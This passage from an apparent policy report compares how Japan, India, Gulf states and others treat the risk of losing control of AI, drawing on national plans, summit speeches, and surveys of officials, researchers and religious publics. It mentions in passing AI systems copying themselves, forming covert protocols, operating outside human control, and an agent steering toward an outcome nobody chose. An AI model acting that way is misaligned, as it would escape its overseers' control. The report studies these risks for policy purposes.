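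Animism alone does not lead to calm, although the protection hypothesis in reverse implies that people who don't believe in human uniqueness should be calmer because they aren't anxious to defend it. In Japanese folklore, very old tools acquire spirits, and in one medieval tale some of them take revenge on the people who threw them out. Someone who thinks a tool can have a will of its own has a reason to fear it that a Marxist like Yang Jianlei does not.

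Some Japanese customs treat machines with unusual respect. Since 2015 a Buddhist temple near Tokyo has held funerals for Sony's Aibo robot dogs, whereas Vice-President Vance said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable. The contrast probably reflects a difference in religious feeling. But it concerns affection for machines, and people can be fond of a machine they cannot control.

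Survey evidence on Japanese attitudes to AI and robots is mixed. When Ipsos polled people in 31 countries in 2023, under a quarter of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the smallest share in any country. But in 2007, when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, the Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they did not represent their countries well.

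In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues used a less direct method, testing which ideas staff at a Japanese and an American university associated most readily. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans, and weapons more strongly with robots. None of the three studies covered AI that escapes control, and the two academic ones predate today's systems. The Ipsos result may also partly reflect how little Japanese people used AI, since people are seldom nervous about products they hardly know.

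Some scholars think the stereotype that Japanese people are at ease with machines owes much to those who benefit from it. Selma Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's Robotics Culture* (2014), describes how Japanese roboticists invoke traditional crafts and values to justify their work and win public acceptance. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2017), examines how the government promoted household robots as part of a conservative vision of family life. Such campaigns may draw on real beliefs, but a state that needs robots to make up for a shortage of workers also has good reason to tell its citizens that they have always liked robots. Their supposed ease with machines may therefore be partly a result of policy.

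### What Japan's law and plans cover

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Government of Japan, 2025) mainly promotes the development and use of AI. It defines AI by its function, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and makes no claim about what machines lack. Its one passage on dangers warns that misuse could "facilitate use for crimes, leak of personal information, copyright infringement" and other harms. The law lets the government investigate such cases and give guidance, but it contains no penalties and does not mention loss of control.

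The first plan under the law, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It lists technical risks such as false outputs, social risks such as bias and crime, and threats to national security such as cyberattacks, but not loss of control. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the animism argument, because it says that the Japanese still use AI too little in daily life and work, and that AI's risks "understandably cause public anxiety". Officials who thought their citizens were naturally at ease with intelligent machines would have less reason to plan how to reassure them.

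The Cabinet approved *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) on 14 July 2026, probably too early to take account of the break-in at Hugging Face that month. The document describes AI agents that plan, act and correct themselves, and notes that "AI creating AI" has become possible. Prime Minister Burnham later called this development a route to a dangerous tipping point, but the Japanese plan treats it as a reason to adopt AI faster. The risks it names include "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", unclear responsibility and cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously. These come close to loss of control, but a chain of malfunctions is an accident, and the plan never raises the possibility that people might be unable to regain control.

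Japan's government proposes measures that could help keep AI under human control. It wants technical standards that build control functions into AI models, and a stronger AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most capable ones. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' voluntary *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) asks companies to prevent "unintended operations or malfunctions" and makes the scope of AI's use "subject to a final decision made by a human".

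Neither the plans nor the guideline appeals to Shinto or Buddhism. If anything, Japanese officials are becoming more interested in what sets people apart. In May 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) called for a shift from asking what AI can do to asking "What Can Only Humans Do?" The Government of Japan's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) also refers to pursuing the value that only humans can create. The plan calls the relevant qualities "people skills and humanness" and lists creativity, critical thinking, judgement, adaptability and communication.

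All five are abilities, so a capable enough machine could refute the claim. Pope Leo's account of dignity does not carry that risk. Japan's officials use the claim to guide education and employment, not to argue that AI is safe. The plan also warns against entrusting thinking and judgement to AI, a concern that resembles the passive form of loss of control.

Japanese officials have probably heard of the active form, even though Japan's law and plans don't mention it. Japan joined the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to issues of control. It also led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries used a voluntary code, agreed in 2023, to ask developers to consider the risk of models copying themselves. These joint texts put Japan on the second step of the scale, "names it", though its law and plans alone would put it on the first.

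### India's fifth risk of six

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the electronics ministry appointed, lists six main categories of risk. The fifth is "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety". It comes after malicious use, bias, failures of transparency and systemic risks such as market concentration, and before national security. The committee does not say that the list is ranked, but its shorter summary of the risks leaves out only loss of control.

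The committee explains that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. It wants people to be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. Where that is impractical, as in high-speed financial trading, it suggests circuit breakers and other automatic limits. A trading program that people halt after a crash has not escaped human control in this report's stricter sense, so the committee partly uses the phrase for ordinary failures. Its passage on future risks comes nearer to the stricter sense, warning that advanced AI systems may create covert protocols or work together in ways that "cause disruptive loss of control".

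These warnings are part of a policy that favours development. The guidelines rest on seven principles called *sutras*, after the short Sanskrit sayings that Indian teachers used to sum up a doctrine. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", states that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Another, "People First", states that humans should have final control over AI "as far as possible". Although the name is ancient, the committee adapted all seven principles from a report on AI in finance that a committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, had published three months earlier.

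The committee concludes that, given its assessment of the risks, India does not need a separate AI law at present. Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", which he contrasted with the EU's detailed rules. The guidelines do recommend requiring human oversight to reduce the risk of losing control, especially in critical infrastructure. Because this recommendation is not binding, India belongs on the second step. The case for placing India there is stronger than the case for Japan, because India named the risk in its own words.

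The risk was less visible a month later, in December, when the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) summarised the guidelines. Its examples of AI's dangers were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. A press summary has to be selective, but these examples match the government's priorities.

### Modi, the Buddha and the paperclips

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. In his main speech (*PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, PMINDIA, 2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune. "India does not see fear in AI," he said. "India sees fortune in AI."

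He still said that people should stay in command of AI while giving it "the open sky". He compared AI with nuclear power, which can destroy or serve. His model for human control was satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to choose. This model fits a chatbot fairly well but an AI agent badly, because an agent also does the driving. The Indian guidelines had already recognised that some systems act too fast for human oversight.

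Modi's support for open AI development is in tension with his aim of human command. He criticised countries and companies that develop AI in secret, and argued that when developers share their code, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". Outsiders do find flaws that a company misses, but a developer who has published a powerful model cannot recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous. Modi wanted openness to widen access, especially for poorer countries, and did not discuss this risk.

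Later that day Modi came closer to the researchers' fear. *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (PMINDIA, 2026) reports that he cited the "paper clip problem", the thought experiment that Zhong Yan used five months later on *Qiushi*'s website. Modi drew a simpler lesson, that clear human values must guide AI and humans must always set its direction. He used the example as an illustration in a list of suggestions about ethics, which also covered data and transparency, and did not say he thought such an outcome likely. Because the example implies a catastrophe, a generous reader could still place India on the third step, "calls it grave".

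His appeals to Indian thought were about conduct. He quoted the Buddha's teaching that right action comes from right understanding to argue for timely and well-intentioned decisions. He used the summit's motto, *Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya* ("welfare for all, happiness for all"), to argue for wide access. He also presented a vision called MANAV, the Hindi word for "human", whose letters stand for ethics, accountability, national sovereignty, inclusion and legitimacy. In a paper, the government's Press Information Bureau calls this a "civilisational perspective" on AI, though most governments could accept all five principles.

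The ancient Samkhya school of Indian philosophy separates pure consciousness from the intellect, which it counts as part of the material world. A follower could conclude that a machine might reason as well as any person without being conscious. Because this view distinguishes a machine's nature from its capability, it gives no reason for complacency about control. Modi did not use this distinction, and he makes no claim in his speeches about whether machines can have minds.

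The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) also quotes the Sanskrit motto, and it groups its subjects under seven *chakras* (here meaning pillars), including skills, energy, science and economic growth. The section on secure and trusted AI endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention loss of control. This omission does not show what any one signatory believes. Britain endorsed the text two months after its AI Security Institute warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The United States, China, Russia, Japan and Saudi Arabia also endorsed it.

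### The soul in Islam

The Quran teaches that God formed the first human from clay and breathed into him of His spirit. It also describes people as God's stewards on earth, who will answer to Him for what they do. Islamic jurists assign religious duties to sane adults, so on the mainstream view a machine has no soul or moral responsibility, and the people who make and use it must answer for the results. Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope to settle how this applies to AI.

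At a winter school in Qatar in 2024, a Dr Rashwani drew a practical rule from these ideas, warning against delegating ethical decisions to AI, according to CILE, a research centre for Islamic law and ethics. He would restrict AI to collecting data and checking facts, so that it remains a tool for ethical reflection and never becomes "an autonomous moral entity". Much like the Vatican on lethal weapons, he uses a claim about nature to limit what people should let machines do. His rule would reduce one of the conditions for loss of control, AI systems' access to important decisions.

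The Quran also gives believers a reason to be cautious about inferring what machines can't do from their lack of a soul. In one verse, the answer given to people who ask about the spirit is that it belongs to God's command and that humans have received only a little knowledge. A Muslim who takes the verse seriously can be certain that no engineer has made a soul and still not know which tasks require one.

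### The Riyadh Charter and Saudi ambitions

The main official attempt to apply Islamic values to AI is the Riyadh Charter. The Saudi data and AI authority launched it in September 2024 with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. ICESCO (2024) described it as a framework in line with the values and ethics of the Islamic world. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that all of ICESCO's 53 member states approved it. According to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics a Moral Compass* (2025), the organisation's director-general, Salim AlMalik, then presented it to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from across the Muslim world.

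*Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (ICESCO, 2024), a paper that ICESCO prepared while drafting the charter, calls AI a "continuation" of Islamic culture's "rich scientific traditions". In the preface, AlMalik warns that the Islamic world may receive only 2 per cent of AI's global benefits by 2030, although it is on course to become the largest community in the world by 2070. The drafters also want to keep Islamic identity intact and protect the central role of the family. They complain that existing charters are presented as universal but ignore local cultures.

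These are fears of being left behind and of cultural loss. But the drafters of the Islamic charter also name the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 as a model, so they knew of a text in which loss of control is a very serious concern. Those principles call for strict control of AI that improves itself and for planning against existential risks. MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* lists fairness, privacy, accountability and "reliability and safety" among the charter's principles. "Reliability and safety" could cover a system that resists its operators or merely one that breaks down.

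Some Saudi commentary does mention the soul. The Arab News opinion article *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate* expresses the hope that Muslims can help design a future in which "the human soul remains safeguarded", and presents the charter as a framework for export. This resembles the protection hypothesis, but the writer sees the threat as a digital world built on Western norms. Madhyamam's *Muslim World League chief calls for global AI ethics framework* reports that Mohammed Al Issa, head of the Muslim World League, a religious organisation based in Mecca, has called for a common ethical framework and warned of the risks of unregulated systems. Neither the article's writer nor Al Issa connects the soul to the risk of losing control of AI.

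Saudi Arabia's 2020 national strategy aims to make the country one of the top 15 in AI by 2030, attract about $20 billion of investment and train 20,000 specialists by the same date. These economic goals give the kingdom good commercial reasons to present AI as compatible with Islam, because religious suspicion would slow its adoption. Saudi Arabia joined the Bletchley Declaration, which puts it on the second step, though joining an agreed text is weaker evidence than India's own guidelines.

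### The Emirates and Iran

If a shared faith produced a shared view of the risk, other Muslim-majority states should resemble Saudi Arabia, and the United Arab Emirates does. Its government presents *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as part of a plan to make the country a "global hub" for AI, with ethical use and privacy among its objectives. The consultancy KPMG, in *The future of AI governance*, says the charter particularly emphasizes human oversight and safety, values it finds consistent with those of the OECD and the EU. The Emirates also joined the Bletchley Declaration.

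But the two countries share much more than Islam. Both are Gulf monarchies using oil money to build AI industries, and both depend on American chips. The interest explanation also predicts this resemblance, so the comparison cannot show whether it comes from religion or economic interests.

Iran would be a better test, because it is also an Islamic state but is hostile to Washington and has little access to advanced American chips. If Iranian officials described the risk as the Saudis do despite these different interests, religion would be a more plausible cause. Even then, Iran's rulers are Shia and the Gulf monarchies are Sunni, which would complicate the comparison. Iran endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but both Gulf states and the United States did too, so its signature is not evidence either way.

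## Surveys of officials and of the public

Confidential surveys should reflect officials' views more accurately than the declarations their governments sign. Ideally, researchers would ask the same officials what machines lack that humans have and how likely people are to lose control of AI. Existing surveys have mostly asked officials about the risks and the public about religion.

### American national security professionals

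The most useful survey of officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87 per cent of whom work or have worked for the US government. Those with government experience had served a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and senior intelligence officials.

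IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered each person $150. It did not aim for a representative sample. Ninety-three per cent of respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. People who agree to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about AI also probably think it matters more than their colleagues do.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the work and was a partner in it. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A funder could more easily influence a survey's questions than a retired general's answers, and the questions in this survey cover catastrophe in unusual detail.

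IST collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so they show what respondents believed before the summer's events.

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them. Both definitions are about performance, so someone who believes that only people have souls could expect either kind of system without contradicting that belief. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems in 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035. The median date for ASI-like systems was 2038, though 20 respondents said they would never arrive. Anyone who thinks machines cannot surpass the human mind would give that answer, but so would an engineer who expects progress to stall.

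### A one-in-three chance of losing control

IST also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, so respondents disagreed widely. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, although the median respondent thought it about twice as likely not to happen.

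It is hard to know what respondents had in mind, because IST's published account paraphrases the question and "outside human control" could describe a breach that engineers contain within days, a slow handover of decisions to machines, or a permanent loss. Other answers suggest that many people read it broadly. Only 26 per cent gave a probability of 10 per cent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Someone can consistently hold all these views only by assuming that most losses of control would be limited or survivable, so the 33 per cent is not an estimate of loss of control in the strict sense.

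IST asked about regaining control only in an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered. None of them was highly confident that the people running an AI system could regain control of it once it had gone further in cyberspace than they intended. The largest group, 48 per cent, said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

For the most quoted result, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that he or she thought society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions, and for 61 per cent of those 56, or about 34 people, the estimate was at or above the limit. The foreword describes them as a majority of respondents, but they are less than a third of the sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers,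 so their estimates may not have exceeded their limits.

Respondents worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about humans losing control of it. Asked to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security, 72 per cent included deliberate misuse by adversaries, and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding their agency to AI. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. Yet 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent opposed this.

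These views are much more cautious than the administration's. In September President Trump called safety concerns a hoax, though the median security professional surveyed had recently put the chance of AI operating outside human control at one in three. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a state's public position reflects what its security experts believe. It does not prove a split inside the government, because many of the respondents had left it.

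### The question about machine minds

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked more than 70 questions but report no results on religion, consciousness or what sets people apart from machines, so their survey cannot test the dismissal hypothesis or the protection hypothesis. The omission doesn't show that such beliefs are unimportant, because a researcher who thought them irrelevant or too personal would have left them out whether or not they matter.

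The respondents' comments provide a little evidence. Some argued that people can still manage systems "without volition". This is very close to the dismissal hypothesis, because it treats a machine's lack of a will as a reason to expect control. IST does not report how many people made this argument. The more common themes were the speed of AI progress, the government's shortage of technical expertise and its dependence on companies. If beliefs about machine minds strongly influenced these officials, more of them might have mentioned the subject, though none of the questions invited them to.

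Two extra questions, one about what machines are and one about what they will be able to do, could have revealed a lot about why estimates of the risk of losing control vary so widely. But a survey of only 111 people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.26 or stronger, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the correlations psychologists find between religion and attitudes to AI are weaker than that.

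### Local and state politicians

Two older surveys covered elected officials who were less involved with AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected positive effects fell from 37 to 22 per cent.

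People rarely change their religion or their beliefs about the mind within a year, so a shift of this size is much more likely to come from what the officials had seen and read. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences over the same months. The result also concerns only change, so an official's worldview might still affect how worried they were to begin with.

Most officials expected familiar dangers. Eighty-three per cent foresaw more surveillance, 69 per cent more misinformation and 59 per cent more political polarisation. Democrats and Republicans expected similar things of most of AI's effects but differed on what to do. In 2023, 84 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI. The Republican figure had been 43 per cent a year earlier. Hatz and colleagues compare officials by party, gender and education but not by religion, so the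 role of religion is unknown.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined party differences more closely. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76 and 70 per cent), but they disagreed sharply about particular uses. Sixty-five per cent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent.

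The study also follows several bills through state legislatures to examine when AI becomes a partisan issue. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial first argued that the algorithms might be racially biased. Opponents in the Republican-dominated legislature disputed this. The supporters then argued that nobody could see how the algorithms worked, dropped the requirement to prove them free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In Colorado two years later, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a strict party-line vote. Insurance associations opposed it and civil rights groups supported it. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favorable politics.

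If the same is true of loss of control, a legislator's position may depend on whether the issue is first presented as a matter of national security or of business regulation. ControlAI's statement in Britain presented superintelligence as a threat to national security, and members of all the main parties could sign it. Legislators can take a position on either basis without having a view about souls or consciousness. This complicates the interest explanation, because a politician's interests may favour different positions depending on how campaigners describe the problem.

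All three surveys are of Americans, so they cannot show whether officials in a country with a different official worldview would answer differently. The most valuable comparisons would also be the hardest to make, because an official in Beijing or Moscow may not trust a promise of confidentiality, especially on a question where the state has a doctrine.

### Which technical beliefs go with concern

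AI researchers advise officials, and one survey asked them about the beliefs behind their concern about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 37 per cent of the experts agreed that future AI systems will be tools of this kind,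 35 per cent that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51 per cent that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned, including many who thought that people overstate the danger.

The belief about turning AI off is a claim about capability, but the statement about tools is ambiguous. An expert might agree with it because they think machines have no inner wants, or because they expect machines never to steer towards outcomes that nobody chose. The agent that ignored the coin did steer towards such an outcome, whether or not it had inner wants. An expert who dismissed the risk because machines lack inner wants would therefore be making the same unsupported inference as an official who dismisses it because machines lack souls. Field's survey cannot show which reading the experts had in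 mind.

The survey statement closest to the topic of consciousness was that some AI systems, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. Fifty-seven per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed. Field's diagram of the statements with the strongest correlations does not include this one. Among these experts, then, concern seems to be more closely related to beliefs about what AI will do than to beliefs about whether it has an inner life.

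AI safety researchers are a possible exception. They were the most worried group and agreed most strongly that AI systems may be moral patients, averaging 4.29 compared with 3.29 for academics. But there were only about ten of them, most from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, and they may simply belong to a community that discusses both subjects.

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of all the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as 21 per cent, which is incompatible with the fuller table.) Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts should come first. That is sensible advice, but worried people also read more about what worries them, and a single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

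### Religion and anxiety about AI

Surveys of the public have asked about religion much more directly. *God or the Machine?* (2026) combines two of them. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The other asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI to be. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI. The American sample included only religious people, so that survey compares more devout people with less devout ones.

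The American survey also tested three possible mediators, which are factors that might explain the link between religious devotion and seeing AI as a threat. If a certain belief explains the link, the link should shrink once researchers take that belief into account. The three mediators would support quite different conclusions about human uniqueness.

The most relevant belief is that God created people in his image, which is a claim of human uniqueness and the basis of Pope Leo's account of dignity. If this belief accounted for the effect, the study would have shown that the protection hypothesis holds for individuals.

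Aversion to playing God is the feeling that people should not interfere with nature or take on powers that belong to God. It concerns what humans may do, and the same person might apply it to cloning or gene editing. Someone can feel it without believing that machines lack anything humans have.

Moral progressivism is a willingness to see moral standards change. Devout people are often less progressive, so they may distrust AI just as they distrust other social changes. Their religion would then matter mainly as a sign of their social and political camp. An earlier study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar link with political outlook, but it covered applications such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis and explicitly excluded AGI.

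*God or the Machine?* concludes that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may shape the relationship between religion and anxiety about AI. This fits explanations based on moral progressivism and aversion to playing God better than one based on the belief that humans are made in God's image. The study shows that religious people can be more anxious about AI, but it only weakly supports the idea that belief in human uniqueness is the reason.

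AI may also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three recent advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although the experiment tested for a temporary change. If daily contact with AI has a similar effect over years, people who are used to AI would become both calmer about it and less religious. A survey would then find more anxiety about AI among religious people even if their faith did not cause it.

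Some attitudes to AI are also resistant to evidence. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Their objection was moral, and people who object on moral grounds do not necessarily think that AI will escape control.

### Religious people who ask AI for advice

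Other studies appear to find the opposite of what *God or the Machine?* found. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies, balancing the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They asked, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from never to once a day or more. They also asked how often people prayed and attended services. People who did these things more often also sought moral advice from AI more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The relationship remained after Zheng and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

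The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues measured how often each person consulted 13 non-religious sources other than AI. On its own, this habit accounted for 81 per cent of the relationship in the first study and 66 per cent in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part of the relationship.

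Part of the result may arise because some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, and the questions about prayer, AI advice and other advice all used the same frequency scale. When Zheng and colleagues asked people how religious they were, on a different scale, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27. They were still clearly positive, so this tendency is unlikely to explain the whole result.

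In the second study, people who prayed and attended services more often were slightly more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike. Zheng and colleagues had predicted this because religious people are used to the idea of minds without bodies. The tendency did not independently explain why they sought more advice from AI. But it suggests that believing in the soul does not stop people from treating a machine as though it had a mind, the behavior that disturbed Vice-President Vance.

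European research has broadly similar findings. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious people are more willing to say they trust AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. This result does not support the idea that faith simply makes people either fearful or calm about AI.

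### Anxiety, trust and belief in loss of control

The survey findings seem to contradict each other mostly because they measure different outcomes. A person can be anxious about AI's effects on society and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* points out that favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI are not opposite ends of one scale, and that the same person can hold both. Expecting people to lose control of AI is different from either attitude.

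| Outcome | What surveys have found | Bearing on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety about AI, or seeing it as a threat | Higher among more religious people in *God or the Machine?* | Indirect, since the fear may be about jobs, morals or faith |
| Trust in AI, or seeking its advice | Higher among more religious people in the work of Zheng and colleagues | Indirect, but heavy reliance could contribute to the passive form |
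| Belief that people could lose control | A median of 33 per cent within ten years among the security professionals of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Direct, but with no results by religion |

The studies of trust suggest that if religious people hand more of their moral decisions to AI, they may add to the passive form of loss of control. Pope Leo and Paolo Benanti both want machines to remain servants, yet some of the most devout people in Zheng and colleagues' samples may be the most likely to let a machine advise them on right and wrong. Asking for advice, however, is very different from obeying it.

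### From the public to officials and states

Even an accurate survey of the public would not show what officials believe, because officials have different education and information and must answer for the consequences of their decisions. A defence official may pray every day and still form a view of AI from test results and intelligence reports. The difference is probably smaller in local government. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 52 per cent of officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so they may have relied on general attitudes, much as other citizens do.

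The effects are also too small to predict an individual's views. The strongest correlation that Zheng and colleagues found between religion and seeking advice was 0.33. Squaring it shows that one measure accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent. Surveys of hundreds of people can detect such effects, but a state may have one president and a handful of ministers who matter, and everything else about them will usually affect their views more than their religion does.

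A pattern that holds among people within each country can reverse when countries are compared. Suppose that in two countries, devout people score 10 points higher than less devout people on a scale of anxiety about AI. In the first country, 80 per cent of people are devout, and the two groups score 40 and 30. In the second, 20 per cent are devout, and the scores are 60 and 50. The average is 38 in the first country and 52 in the second, so the more religious country is less anxious, even though devout people are more anxious in both. Something else, such as economic growth or how much people use AI, would explain the difference between the countries.

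Parties, ministries and companies all influence a state's position, and a single leader can override them, so the position is not the average of officials' beliefs. The views of the American security professionals had no obvious effect on what their president said in September. In a more centralised state, one person's worldview could matter more than one would expect from any survey.

Public attitudes can still influence policy through elections. Suppose a government addresses loss of control because devout voters are anxious about AI, while its ministers privately think the risk is small. A comparison of states would show the more religious country taking the risk more seriously, as the protection hypothesis predicts. But the ministers would be acting to stay in office, not because of their own beliefs about human uniqueness.

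## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No survey has yet asked the same officials both what machines lack and how likely people are to lose control of AI, so the best evidence for a link between the two beliefs is what states say and do. The table shows where each state stood in early December 2026. The United States entry covers the federal executive, because California and several members of Congress take the risk much more seriously. The table omits the Soviet Union because no machine of its time could have escaped human control.

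Any ranking of countries in the AI race is approximate, but the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

| State | Human uniqueness claim | Nature or capability | Step on the scale | Harm officials name first | Position in the AI race |
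| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holy See | A soul, and dignity as God's image | Nature | Names it | Domination by the few who own AI | No AI industry |
| China | Labour and consciousness | Nature | Calls it grave | Threats to social stability | Second |
| Russia | Priority of the spiritual, in a decree that does not mention machines | Nature | Barely names it | Dependence on foreign models | Far behind, trying to catch up |
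| United States | No official claim, though many leaders believe in the soul | Nature | Barely names it | Losing the race to China | First |
| United Kingdom | No official claim, though bishops speak of God's image, wisdom and love | Mostly nature | Acts on it | AI that advances faster than people can oversee it | Far behind, but strong in testing |
| Japan | "Humanness", meaning abilities such as creativity | Capability | Names it | Misuse, for instance in crime | Behind, wants wider use |
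| India | No official claim | – | Names it | Malicious use | Behind, wants wider access |
| Saudi Arabia | A soul and responsibility to God, in Islamic teaching | Nature | Names it | Being left behind | Building an industry with American chips |

Almost every uniqueness claim in the table is about what machines are. Only Japan's officials make one about what machines can do, so most of these states lack the kind of claim that would justify dismissing the risk of losing control of AI.

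A state's official worldview doesn't predict how concerned it is about losing control of AI. Britain and China rank highest on the scale but have little in common philosophically, and the Holy See ranks level with Japan and India. A state's position in the AI race doesn't predict its concern either. Russia is far behind the United States, but both are barely on the second step. Britain and Japan are both American allies with far less computing power than China, yet they are two steps apart. With only eight states and several debatable placements, even a clear pattern would be weak evidence.

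Six of the eight states first accepted a text that named the problem of control in November 2023, when they all joined the Bletchley Declaration on the same day. Their traditions include Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Shinto and Marxism. The Holy See and Russia did not join, and named the risk later, in January 2025 and autumn 2026 respectively. Signing a declaration is easy, but these signatures show that none of the six governments was stopped by its official worldview from acknowledging the risk.

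### The Holy See and China

Catholic doctrine and Chinese Communist Party theory disagree about whether God exists, but writers in both traditions conclude that machines have no mind and that people might lose control of them anyway. The Vatican's departments wrote in 2025 that human control over AI may diminish, and *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. So neither belief in the soul nor Marxism can be necessary for taking the risk seriously.

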